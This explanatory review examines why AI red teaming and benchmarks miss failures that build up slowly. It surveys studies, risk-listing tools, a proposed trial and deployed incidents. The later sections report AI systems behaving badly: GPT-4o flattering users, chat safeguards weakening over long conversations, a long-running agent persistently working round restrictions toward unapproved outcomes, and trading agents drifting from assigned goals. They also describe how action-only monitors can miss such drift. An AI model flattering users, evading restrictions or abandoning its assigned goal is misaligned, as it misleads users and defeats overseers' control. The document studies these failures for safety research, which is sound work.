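Ten participants reused existing datasets and mostly adopted their definitions of harm. One noticed that a popular dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most were rewordings of the same few. Another concentrated on illegal suggestions because he thought them "most important and most straightforward". If a dataset contains no slow failures, later datasets based on it may not either, even if the people who build them could easily name some.

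Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns red-teamers' prompts into automated evaluations that it can rerun quickly and cheaply. This suits failures that a prompt can trigger, but the evaluations will also miss any slow failure that the red team left out.

Many participants also had little experience of red teaming. Six had done it for about two years, seven for one year, and many others for only a few months. The newest had had little chance to see a failure that takes two school terms to appear. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, such as a teacher, who might notice such a failure.

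Benchmarks have much the same limits. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 143 (68%) test single-turn interactions and 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks. Only two look for risks nobody has anticipated. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand each risk, not how fast it develops, so their review doesn't count slow failures either.

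They also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) score mainly by pass or fail, which makes gradual change hard to see. For example, the homework assistant could praise weak work slightly more warmly after every update and still pass.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often users meet the situation it tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that the homework assistant gives a dangerous reply to one message in 1,000, and a pupil sends 30 messages a day, five days a week, for ten weeks. If the failures are independent, she has a 78% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply in those 1,500 messages. The recommended calculation would reveal this risk, which is easy to miss in a benchmark score of 99.9%. But it wouldn't reveal that she had stopped trying problems herself, because that can happen without a single bad reply. With a failure rate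 of zero, the calculated risk would be zero however many messages she sent.

A benchmark based on laws and policies can still miss slow-onset failures. AIR 2024 takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, but it tests models one turn at a time. After examining it closely, Yu and colleagues praised its coverage of those categories and suggested adding tests for manipulation that builds up over time.

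### Months of testing and minutes of use

Feffer and colleagues used reports and news stories to study six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by companies. The exercises tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they show early practice and may not reflect what is done today. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and people at a live event could do only one task. Teams of experts had more freedom. In two cases, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release.

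A six-month red-teaming campaign can miss slow failures because each exposure to the model may be much shorter. If forty experts each start a new fifty-minute conversation every day for six months, no exposure lasts longer than fifty minutes. They would observe months of use only if they kept returning to the same accounts.

We sort tests by exposure time, which we define as the longest stretch of connected use that a tester observes or simulates before judging the result, regardless of how many people took part or how many weeks they worked. "One exchange" is a prompt and its reply. "One session" is a conversation or task that ends in one sitting. "Longer" means that something carries over from one sitting to the next, and it includes tests that use accounts with a made-up history and tests that compare model versions.

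| Practice | Exposure time under this rule |
|---|---|
| 19 of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | One exchange |
| The other 3 practitioners | One session |
| 143 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues | One exchange |
| The other 67 benchmarks | Unclear: a two-turn chat and a much longer task would both count |
| Crowdworkers' tasks described by Feffer and colleagues | One session of 30 to 50 minutes |
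| Campaigns of six or seven months, in the same study | Unclear: the length of a campaign doesn't show how long testers followed any one user or task |

Nothing in the table clearly counts as "longer". The same rule would work for a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A developer could truthfully report months of red teaming that consisted entirely of short chats, so it is more useful to know how long each test followed one user or task.

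The topic of a test doesn't determine its exposure time either. Ahmad and colleagues' example questions for red-teamers include whether the model refuses to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm, which a tester can check in one exchange. The same topic may also include whether months of conversation leave a lonely user more isolated, which a tester could not find out in an afternoon.

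### Forms and categories that leave out speed

People might think more about slow failures if the forms they fill in included a question about how long a harm takes to develop. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required researchers to add a statement to each paper about its possible effects on society. In its call for papers, NeurIPS asked for positive and negative outcomes, including "future societal consequences", but not for when these might occur.

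Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements from the 1,899 papers. They treated the time frame of an impact as a separate theme from what the impact was and whom it affected. This is unusual among these studies, and it shows that researchers can code for time. But a time frame doesn't show how fast a harm develops. A harm predicted "within ten years" could build up over the whole decade or happen in one day near the end.

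Researchers could look for both, since *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) provides a dataset of all 1,898 statements (its count is one lower). But most statements, though long enough to name a harm, are probably too short to explain how pupils, teachers and a product change together over two terms. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that most submissions had a section of about 100 words and about 9% had none. They also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement.

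Collections of AI risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, include slow harms but don't necessarily label them as slow.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the AI Risk Repository, whose March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. One category covers over-reliance on AI, and another includes people losing the ability to think for themselves because they delegate too much to it.

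The repository also has a "timing" label, which records only whether a risk occurs before or after deployment. If the homework assistant writes a whole essay on its first day and pupils stop trying after ten weeks, both failures get the same label because both occur after deployment. *Astra* (2026), another classification of AI risks, divides timing into development, deployment and usage. Its usage category includes both over-reliance and the malicious use of AI for disinformation, which can take minutes.

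Slattery and colleagues could not attribute 21% of the risks they coded to a human or an AI system alone, because the risk came from the interaction between the two or its source was unclear. They note that existing frameworks rarely explain how such interactions cause harm. Many slow failures probably come from such interactions. The pupil's declining effort, for example, depends on both what the assistant offers and how she responds.

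Official descriptions of red teaming can also omit any mention of time. The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, including "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Slow failures would fit this definition, but it sets no period over which to look for them. The European Commission's chapter for general-purpose models mentions speed, but as a reason to treat a fast risk as systemic.

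Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise, including what stage of development the model is in and whether the exercise has a time limit. A question about how long each harm takes to appear would be easy to add, and the answer would show whether the time limit makes sense.

### Why testers may leave out slow failures

The availability heuristic could explain the lack of tests for slow failures if red-teamers don't think of such failures, but they could also think of them and have good reasons not to test for them.

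Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Crowdsourced teams generally concentrated on quick successes, so they may have left harder areas untested even if they were aware of them. Experts explored different risks in more detail, but they had more time and more knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Testing with crowdworkers who have plenty of time and open-ended instructions would help to separate the effects of time and knowledge, but Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that did this.

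The way employers and researchers score tests could have a similar effect. Many of the practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues judged their work partly by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model fail. Suppose a red-teamer has 40 hours and her employer counts successes. If an ordinary attempt takes half an hour and one in five succeeds, she can expect 16 successes. If she instead spends all 40 hours building accounts with months of made-up history, for an even chance of exposing one slow failure, she can expect half a success.

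With these invented numbers, the slow test is worth choosing only if its one finding is worth more than 32 ordinary ones. But the 16 successes might be repeats of only three problems, and if her employer counted distinct problems, that threshold would fall to six. Changing the score could therefore make slow tests more attractive, though it wouldn't make slow failures easier to recall.

Release dates also add pressure to choose shorter tests. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. If the release date is more or less fixed, a test that ends after it can't affect the decision to release, so a manager choosing between tests may reasonably prefer one that ends sooner.

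Red-teamers' role may also influence what they imagine. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers may have to think like a harasser or a terrorist, and quotes one who said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Thinking this way is useful for finding misuse, but less useful for finding a failure in which the pupil, the teacher and the developer all mean well.

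Gillespie and colleagues also say that user complaints and critical press coverage have fuelled red teaming. Dramatic events could therefore dominate a company's list of risks, as they dominated the newspaper in the study of causes of death. The company could then overlook slow failures even if every employee had an excellent memory.

Finally, some slow failures can't appear in any session with a professional tester. For example, a red-teamer posing as a pupil can't show whether using the AI would erode a real pupil's writing skills. It is reasonable to leave that failure out of a two-hour test, provided someone else looks for it.

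Researchers could compare these explanations by asking red-teamers to list possible failures and write a test plan. Everyone would have the same half hour to write the list, and the instructions would ask for every failure, including those nobody could test in time. Otherwise, people might leave out slow failures because they saw no use in listing them. The researchers would then change one condition at a time.

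| Main explanation | What researchers should see | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recall | Few slow failures on the list, though people know of more | A cue such as "what builds up over months?" |
| Lack of knowledge | Few slow failures, even after a cue | A team member who has watched people use similar products for a long time |
| Inherited categories | Few slow failures when people start from an existing dataset, more when they start from a blank page | A blank page |
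| Deadlines and scoring | Slow failures on the list but not in the test plan | A longer contract, and pay that doesn't depend on the number of successes |
| An adversary's role | Slow failures with an attacker, but few without one | Instructions to look for ways the product could let users down |
| Limits of what a session can show | Slow failures on the list, marked for study after release | A long trial with real users |

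More than one explanation could be true. A red-teamer might recall few slow failures and also lack the time to test those she does recall. A cue would then help her list more of them but wouldn't give her time to test them. Existing studies support time pressure and inherited categories more directly than poor recall, but that may only be because they asked people about their work and did not test their recall.

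### Whether to leave slow failures to monitoring

Real users do things that testers don't expect, and they use a product for much longer than any red-teaming contract lasts. Some people might therefore argue that red teams should concentrate on what they can find before release and leave slow harms to monitoring afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues give this view some support by noting that a single exchange can't show whether a model complies with every policy, and that OpenAI may enforce some policies through monitoring and action against accounts. They don't say that red teams should ignore slow harms, though, and action against accounts is better suited to misuse than to dependence.

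Monitoring can also find failures that nobody has listed. One participant in the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues set 22 risk categories before testing began. Another read real conversations between users and a chatbot and grouped the risks he found into six types. Reading conversations is more subjective, but it can reveal problems that fall outside any preset category. If the conversations came from the same users over several months, it might also reveal problems that develop slowly.

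Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a broad exercise in critical thinking, and that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in individual models. They want red teams to examine every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and to consider long-term effects such as changes in users' behaviour. The paper is conceptual and includes no survey or experiment.

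Under this proposal, a red team would ask during the design stage whether users might come to rely too much on the product. After release, it would check whether the company's monitoring could detect a gradual decline. Majumdar and colleagues say that many organisations track basic technical measures but not gradual loss of performance or changes in behaviour that affect safety, though they give no figures. They also recommend watching for behavioural drift as an ongoing part of red teaming.

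Their discussion of retirement raises another problem. People may keep outdated beliefs about what an old system could do and apply them to its replacement. In the homework example, a teacher who spent two terms learning to trust one assistant's feedback might read just as few essays when the school switches to a worse one. Monitoring of the old product would have ended by then, and monitoring of the new one might show nothing unusual.

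The proposal would be expensive. Ahmad and colleagues say OpenAI's external red teaming already takes a lot of time and money, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach would be hard to coordinate. More monitoring can also produce so many false alarms that staff start ignoring alarms.

The strongest reason to involve red teams before release is that monitoring often needs a baseline. If 55% of pupils' first messages to the homework assistant in December include an attempt at the problem, the developer needs a figure from September to tell whether pupils are trying less. Some baselines have to be collected before pupils start using the assistant. For example, measuring whether it affects how well they write unaided requires samples of their writing from before they used it.

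So a red team could reasonably leave the ten-week test to others, but someone has to identify the failure and choose how to measure it before launch. Otherwise the company will probably monitor whatever its software already records, which might include the number of messages and complaints but not how many essays a teacher reads herself.

### Whether red teams already worry too much about distant risks

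Gillespie and colleagues make a seemingly opposite criticism, that many red teams pay more attention to "ungrounded, existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival or future) than to problems people already face. If they are right, asking red teams to think further ahead could worsen this imbalance.

They offer no data for this claim and say that their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study. They also list harms that both red teams and social media moderators encounter, including hate speech, harassment and graphic violence. These are current harms, and a tester can usually find them in one reply. The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed also worked mainly on such harms, but most of them were academics, and a company's red team may divide its time differently.

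A distant risk need not be a slow one, so the claim, even if true, doesn't show that red teams spend too much time on slow failures. Testing the claim would require recording how red teams spend their hours and assessing separately whether each harm could happen with today's systems and how long it takes to build up. Pupils' growing dependence on a homework assistant would count as both current and slow, so Gillespie and colleagues' criticism would be a reason to give it more attention.

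## Trials of tools that prompt developers to list AI harms

Several research groups have built software that helps developers think of more harms and tested it on people. These trials are closer to an AI team's work than the premortem studies are, because participants considered AI products. But the researchers mostly counted harms or asked people to rate them, and none appears to have recorded how long each harm would take to develop.

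### How the tools suggest harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool based on a grid. The rows were people an AI system could affect, listed by a language model, and the columns were ways the system could misbehave, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant. For each cell, the tool wrote the start of a short story, ending in "you may be harmed because", and crowdworkers or the language model GPT-3 completed it. A grid makes people consider combinations they might otherwise skip. But these columns all described errors, so the grid left out harms that arise when a system works well, such as a pupil no longer practising because an AI assistant is so useful.

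*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that appears beside the window where a developer writes a prompt. It shows news reports of related AI incidents and a tree of possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms to them. A language model writes the tree, and the developer can edit it. Because the tree starts with uses rather than errors, it can include harm from a product that works as intended.

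More recent tools rely heavily on records of past problems. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) retrieves risks from the "model cards" (short public descriptions) of similar models and from 649 recorded incidents, then uses a language model to adapt them to the model being assessed. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product with the most relevant of 2,034 past incidents, then uses a language model to describe how something similar could happen again.

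These tools can pass on only what somebody wrote down, which may not be much. Rao and colleagues found that 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and that the text in 96% of those was copied from other cards. RiskRAG also ranks risks higher if they have already caused a recorded incident, so a slow harm that never produces an incident would rank lower even if the tool found it.

### What counted as success

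Most of the trials counted the harms that participants listed. Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people at Google who write prompts for AI applications. Each listed harms from an email summariser for up to ten minutes without an aid, from a toxic-text detector for up to 25 minutes with an aid, and from an article summariser for up to ten minutes without an aid. Fourteen people used Farsight as the aid, 14 used a simpler version of it, and 14 used a document that combined two existing guides.

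People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first. Those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the changes differed between groups, but the gap between the two tool groups and the document group is large.

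The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because the raters hardly agreed with each other, and ratings this noisy could easily hide a difference. Their agreement scores were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams to list the risks of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating kidneys to patients. Half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, further ideas, related incidents or help with grouping their notes. Teams with the tool listed 96 risks for the chatbot, and teams without it listed 80. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42. Raters judged the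 AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible, probable and severe than the other teams', but no more novel.

The chatbot workshops combined three brainstorming methods with two conditions (AI or no AI), and the kidney workshops combined two methods with the same conditions. There were ten combinations and ten workshops, so only one team tried each combination. A single talkative team could account for the 16 extra chatbot risks.

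The trial of RiskRAG came closest to measuring what people do with a list of risks. Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models, then gave them risk information and let them reconsider. After reading RiskRAG's report, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% after reading ordinary model cards. Developers and designers also mentioned significantly more risks when explaining their choices. Because they could take those risks from the report, the trial shows that people used the list but doesn't show that they became better at identifying risks themselves.

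A language model compared the incidents suggested by RiskLens with those from a generic method and preferred RiskLens in 86.2% of cases, and in 85.3% of cases for products from the following twenty months. The second figure shows that the suggestions still looked relevant to newer products, but it does not measure whether those products later failed in the suggested ways. A language model also supplied the relevance scores for training, so the result partly reflects agreement between models, although Tang and colleagues checked a sample against human judgement.

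### Repeated, cascading and urgent harms

These trials have no data on the onset of harms, so they do not test whether such tools help people think of slow harms. Some measured things that are easy to mistake for slowness.

Buçinca and colleagues compared one-time errors with accumulated ones across five AI systems and found no significant difference in the kinds of harm people and GPT-3 described. They suggest their wording may have been too weak, since one version said the system misjudged "a post" and the other said "posts". Repeated errors also needn't be slow, because a system can make a hundred in an afternoon. The analysis compared broad categories such as well-being and loss of rights, so it would have missed any slower harms that the accumulated version produced within the same categories.

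In Wang and colleagues' trial, more people considered "cascading" harms after using Farsight. One participant reasoned that a company whose software rejects good applicants would lose money in the long run. Other cascading harms are faster. If an assistant reveals a pupil's address, someone could go to the pupil's home the same evening. The category also included harm from a product that works as expected, such as pupils using it to cheat, which can happen on the first day.

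RiskLens has users rate a risk's urgency, meaning how promptly someone should address it. A slow harm can be urgent in this sense because the developer may need to collect a baseline before launch.

The most relevant finding is Govers and colleagues' impression, from reading the lists, that the risks people thought of were more "systemic and longitudinal" than the AI tool's, which mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. They did not count the risks of each kind, but the impression suggests that relying on a model could make a list less likely to include slow harms.

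Wang and colleagues' participants listed 989 harms, some of them for a maths tutor much like the homework assistant. If the lists still exist, two people could run a first test in a few days by sorting the harms by onset and checking whether the share of slow harms rose after participants used Farsight.

### Overlap, false entries and omissions

If a language model writes the list, the developer needs to know what the list leaves out and how much of it is wrong, but there are few figures for either. Of the 4,113 entries that Buçinca and colleagues collected, 7% were nonsense or described no actual harm, and GPT-3 wrote just over a third of those. An entry could pass this check if it was sensible and relevant, even if the harm was unlikely.

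Rao and colleagues compared the risks RiskRAG retrieved for 215 popular models with those the developers had listed. At the setting they chose for their user studies, it retrieved 75% of the developers' risks, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched any on the developers' lists. For example, if a developer had listed eight risks, the tool would retrieve roughly 30, including six of the eight.

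The other 24 are not necessarily false. The researchers examined ten models closely and found that most of the retrieved risks were relevant, including some the developers had left out. But the 75% may overstate the tool's performance, because it is measured against the developers' lists. A slow harm that no developer had listed would not count as an omission.

Someone still has to read all 30. People who reviewed AHA!'s output told Buçinca and colleagues that developers could find it easier to think of harms but then face a demanding job checking them. One participant in Govers and colleagues' workshops said that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short. Slow harms are probably harder to check than fast ones, because a reviewer can't quickly test whether they occur.

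Researchers have also used language models for STPA, a formal method of hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Completing a task within an analysis is probably easier than noticing that the analysis left out someone it should have included, such as a teacher.

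The tool can also change between analyses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and identifies hazards such as results from different model versions and a set of rules that changes between runs. If a team repeats its analysis every month to look for drift in a product, a new entry could come from a change in the tool rather than in the product.

None of these studies compares harms listed by a leading 2026 model with harms listed by experts. Govers and colleagues' tool used GPT-4.1, and RiskLens used the even older GPT-4o. Newer models may miss fewer harms, but showing this would require a new comparison.

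### Whether a model shares people's blind spots

Language models learn from what people write, and people probably write more about sudden failures than gradual ones. The newspaper in the study of causes of death, for example, reported no deaths from diabetes. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the general concern that biases in training data could affect which harms a model lists.

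Fine-tuning models on news coverage could strengthen their bias toward sudden failures. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes models fine-tuned on harms reported in the news. The researchers judged the models' output on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a list of only sudden failures could score well on all four.

However, AI models are also trained on research about education, automation and habits, so a model may be able to list slow causes that a red-teamer has never heard of. In the recall model, those causes would have a low but nonzero weight, and a prompt about what builds up over months might bring them out. No study seems to have tested this directly.

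Asking the model repeatedly might not help much. Suppose a product has ten slow causes of failure and each of the model's lists includes one of them on average. If every cause has an independent 10% chance of appearing on each list, ten lists will together include six or seven of the causes on average. But if the same cause appears every time, ten lists will include only that one. A team might also take the lists' similarity as a sign that nothing was missing.

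Researchers disagree about how alike a model's answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its main example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. They found that the answers did not fall into the two groups that the earlier paper had claimed, and they attribute much of the measured similarity to all the answers responding to the same request. Some similarity remained, though, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

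Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This is encouraging for hazard lists, but metaphors are a poor proxy for them because a new hazard has to be something that could happen, not just something different.

Combining harms listed by people and models may add more variety than collecting more from either alone. For software that monitors workplace messages, Buçinca and colleagues found an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per affected group from crowdworkers, 14.1 from GPT-3 and 19.2 from both together. But the combined set was also about twice as large as either set alone, so a fairer comparison would have asked GPT-3 alone for twice as many harms.

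### A trial that would measure slow failures

To find out whether prompts recover slow causes, researchers could randomly assign teams of three developers or red-teamers to different instructions. Each team would spend 20 minutes listing ways a new product could fail, then another 20 minutes following one of these:

| Group | Instruction for the second 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| No prompt | "Keep working on your list." |
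| More causes | "Add ten more causes." |
| Time periods | "Add ten more causes: two whose harm would show within a day, two within a month, three that would take up to six months to build up, and three that would take up to a year." |

The main comparison would be between the "more causes" and "time periods" groups, because they have the same target and differ only in whether the instruction mentions time. The group with no prompt would show what people add when they are given only more time to think.

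Two coders would then sort every cause by how long its harm takes to build up, without knowing which group wrote it. They should practise on a separate set of lists first, because Wang and colleagues' raters agreed so little. The "time periods" group would almost certainly list more slow causes, since its instruction asks for them, but the extra causes could be guesses that never come true.

The main outcome should therefore be the number of slow failures that a team named and that researchers confirmed during the product's first year. A match would need the right mechanism, so "the assistant remembers old mistakes and keeps exercises too easy" could count, but "pupils learn less" could not.

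Researchers would seal the lists before launch, because people who had seen them might later find more of whatever failures the longer lists contain. The people looking for failures would also need records that can show slow harm, such as regular tests that pupils take without the assistant and comparisons of every version with the first. Online complaints could add to these records. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes using language models to identify and classify AI harms from social media discussions, although users can post only about harm they have noticed.

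A standard formula gives the number of teams needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between teams. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose researchers confirm ten slow failures per product. If "more causes" teams name two of them on average, "time periods" teams name three, and σ is 1.5, then n is about 36, so three groups would need 108 teams, or 324 people. Dividing the teams equally among three products would make the result depend less on any one product's failures.

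These assumptions are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them.

| Assumption | Teams per group |
|---|---|
| As above: two failures named out of ten, against three | 36 |
| The difference is half a failure instead of one | 142 |
| Researchers confirm only five failures, and teams name 1 against 1.5 (σ about 1.06) | 71 |
| The effect is as large as Farsight's on the number of harms of any kind (1.21 standard deviations) | 11 |

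Planning a trial around an effect like Farsight's would be risky, because listing more harms is easier than naming the slow ones that later happen. The third row also shows that searching for failures after launch matters as much as recruiting teams, because researchers who confirm half as many failures need about twice as many teams.

The trial should also count the fast failures that each team named. A team that spends most of its extra time on slow causes may miss a jailbreak that another team finds, and a developer would want to know about that tradeoff before adopting the prompt.

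Researchers could give the same three instructions to a language model, perhaps 30 times each. The model's training would have to end before the products' launch, and it could not have web access, since otherwise its lists could draw on reports of what went wrong. For each instruction, researchers should report both the average number of confirmed failures per list and the number of different confirmed failures across all 30 lists, because the average would hide repetition. Thirty lists from one model are not equivalent to lists from thirty teams, so testing whether models in general miss the same failures as people would require several models from different developers.

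## Slow failures in deployed AI systems and tests long enough to show them

Nobody seems to have run a trial like the one just described, but people have now used AI products long enough for some slow failures to appear. A better prompt for listing risks might have helped with a failure that nobody foresaw, but not with one that a company had already discussed and never tested.

### The flattering update of April 2025

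On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and began returning everyone to an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on the company's standard sets of test questions before release. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

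OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, for some time. But no launch test tracked it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Staff had already thought of sycophancy, so a failure to identify the risk can't alone explain why the company didn't test for it.

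The flattery was visible in a single reply, so it was not a slow-onset failure. Emotional over-reliance, one of the harms OpenAI was worried about, would probably take longer to develop, but the company withdrew the update before anyone could find out whether it would.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation of the sycophancy, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. People give these ratings soon after a reply. A pupil may well give a thumbs-up to a homework assistant that writes her whole essay, and she won't go back and change it when she does badly in a test ten weeks later.

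OpenAI had also assessed several changes separately, including the new ratings signal and better use of memory, and each had looked beneficial. Its early view was that together they may have caused the problem. Checking each change on its own can therefore miss a failure, just as comparing each version only with the previous one can.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many messages. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about this weakness but didn't say whether anyone had suspected it before release, so it is unclear whether it was unforeseen or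 merely untested.

In the same month, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over a period of months. The allegations don't establish what caused his death, but they describe the kind of case that tests of single replies are likely to miss.

When a safeguard weakens within one conversation, a tester can reproduce the failure by continuing to chat for an afternoon. Problems that span many conversations are harder to reproduce. OpenAI said it was still researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. A tester who read only the second chat might see nothing wrong with it.

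OpenAI has since worked on both problems. It has developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and in May 2026 it announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claims that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. If that means one failure in 20 such conversations, and the failures are independent, someone who has 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one bad response. The failure rate should be much lower in ordinary conversations, but a person in a long crisis may have many difficult ones.

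### What OpenAI found only by using a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest example of a failure that tests missed and that then appeared in use. The company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model it had built to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to find a way round it, in one case for about an hour. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the steps were leading towards an outcome that nobody would have approved.

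OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

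The replay is useful evidence about failures OpenAI already knew of, but much weaker evidence about other failures. OpenAI also notes that the model won't necessarily repeat the same action in a replay.

OpenAI calls these failures "novel", but people outside the company had described something similar more than a year earlier. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) that at first changes only the files it is supposed to, then gradually moves into forbidden directories. Whether a failure counts as foreseen therefore depends on how specific the description has to be. The general idea that an agent might exceed its limits had already been published, but a tester also needs a situation in which this would happen and a task long enough to show it.

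### Tests of goal drift in agents

Arike and colleagues built such a situation with a stock-trading simulation. An AI agent manages a fund and has one goal, such as maximising profit. It receives news reports and emails that favour a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, though none contains a direct instruction to switch. Goal drift is the agent's tendency to move away from its original goal.

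The researchers first measured what share of its available money the agent invested in line with its goal when nothing pushed it the other way. They then subtracted the share that it invested this way under pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Any negative result counts as zero.

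The experiments covered four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Instructions that also told the agent to ignore the competing goal nearly eliminated the drift.

Stronger instructions were less effective when the agent had to change course. In another version, the agent first pursued profit as a step towards cutting emissions, then had to recognise when to go back to cutting emissions and sell its polluting shares. Agents drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64. Each step represents a quarter of a year, so 64 steps cover 16 simulated years.

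Agents drifted more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions. For example, almost all the new shares Claude 3.5 Haiku bought were the right ones, but it failed to sell many of the old ones. A monitor that checks only an agent's actions could miss this. It could also miss a homework assistant that stops correcting one kind of mistake, because none of the assistant's replies contain anything false.

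To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues also replaced the first phase with one filler message of the same length, and most agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the patterns in their own history, and that the length of the history matters less. If so, a tester who pads an account with six weeks of filler won't reproduce the effect of six weeks of real exchanges. The made-up history has to contain the kind of behaviour that the assistant might copy.

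In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps under pressure, although GPT-4o mini still did. This result may not show progress, because Arike and colleagues had warned that their test was already too easy for the best model they tried and shouldn't be used to compare future models.

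Menon and colleagues then made the test harder by having GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps before a newer model took over its work. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer test where the goal also changed, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Like the older agents, most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell what they already held.

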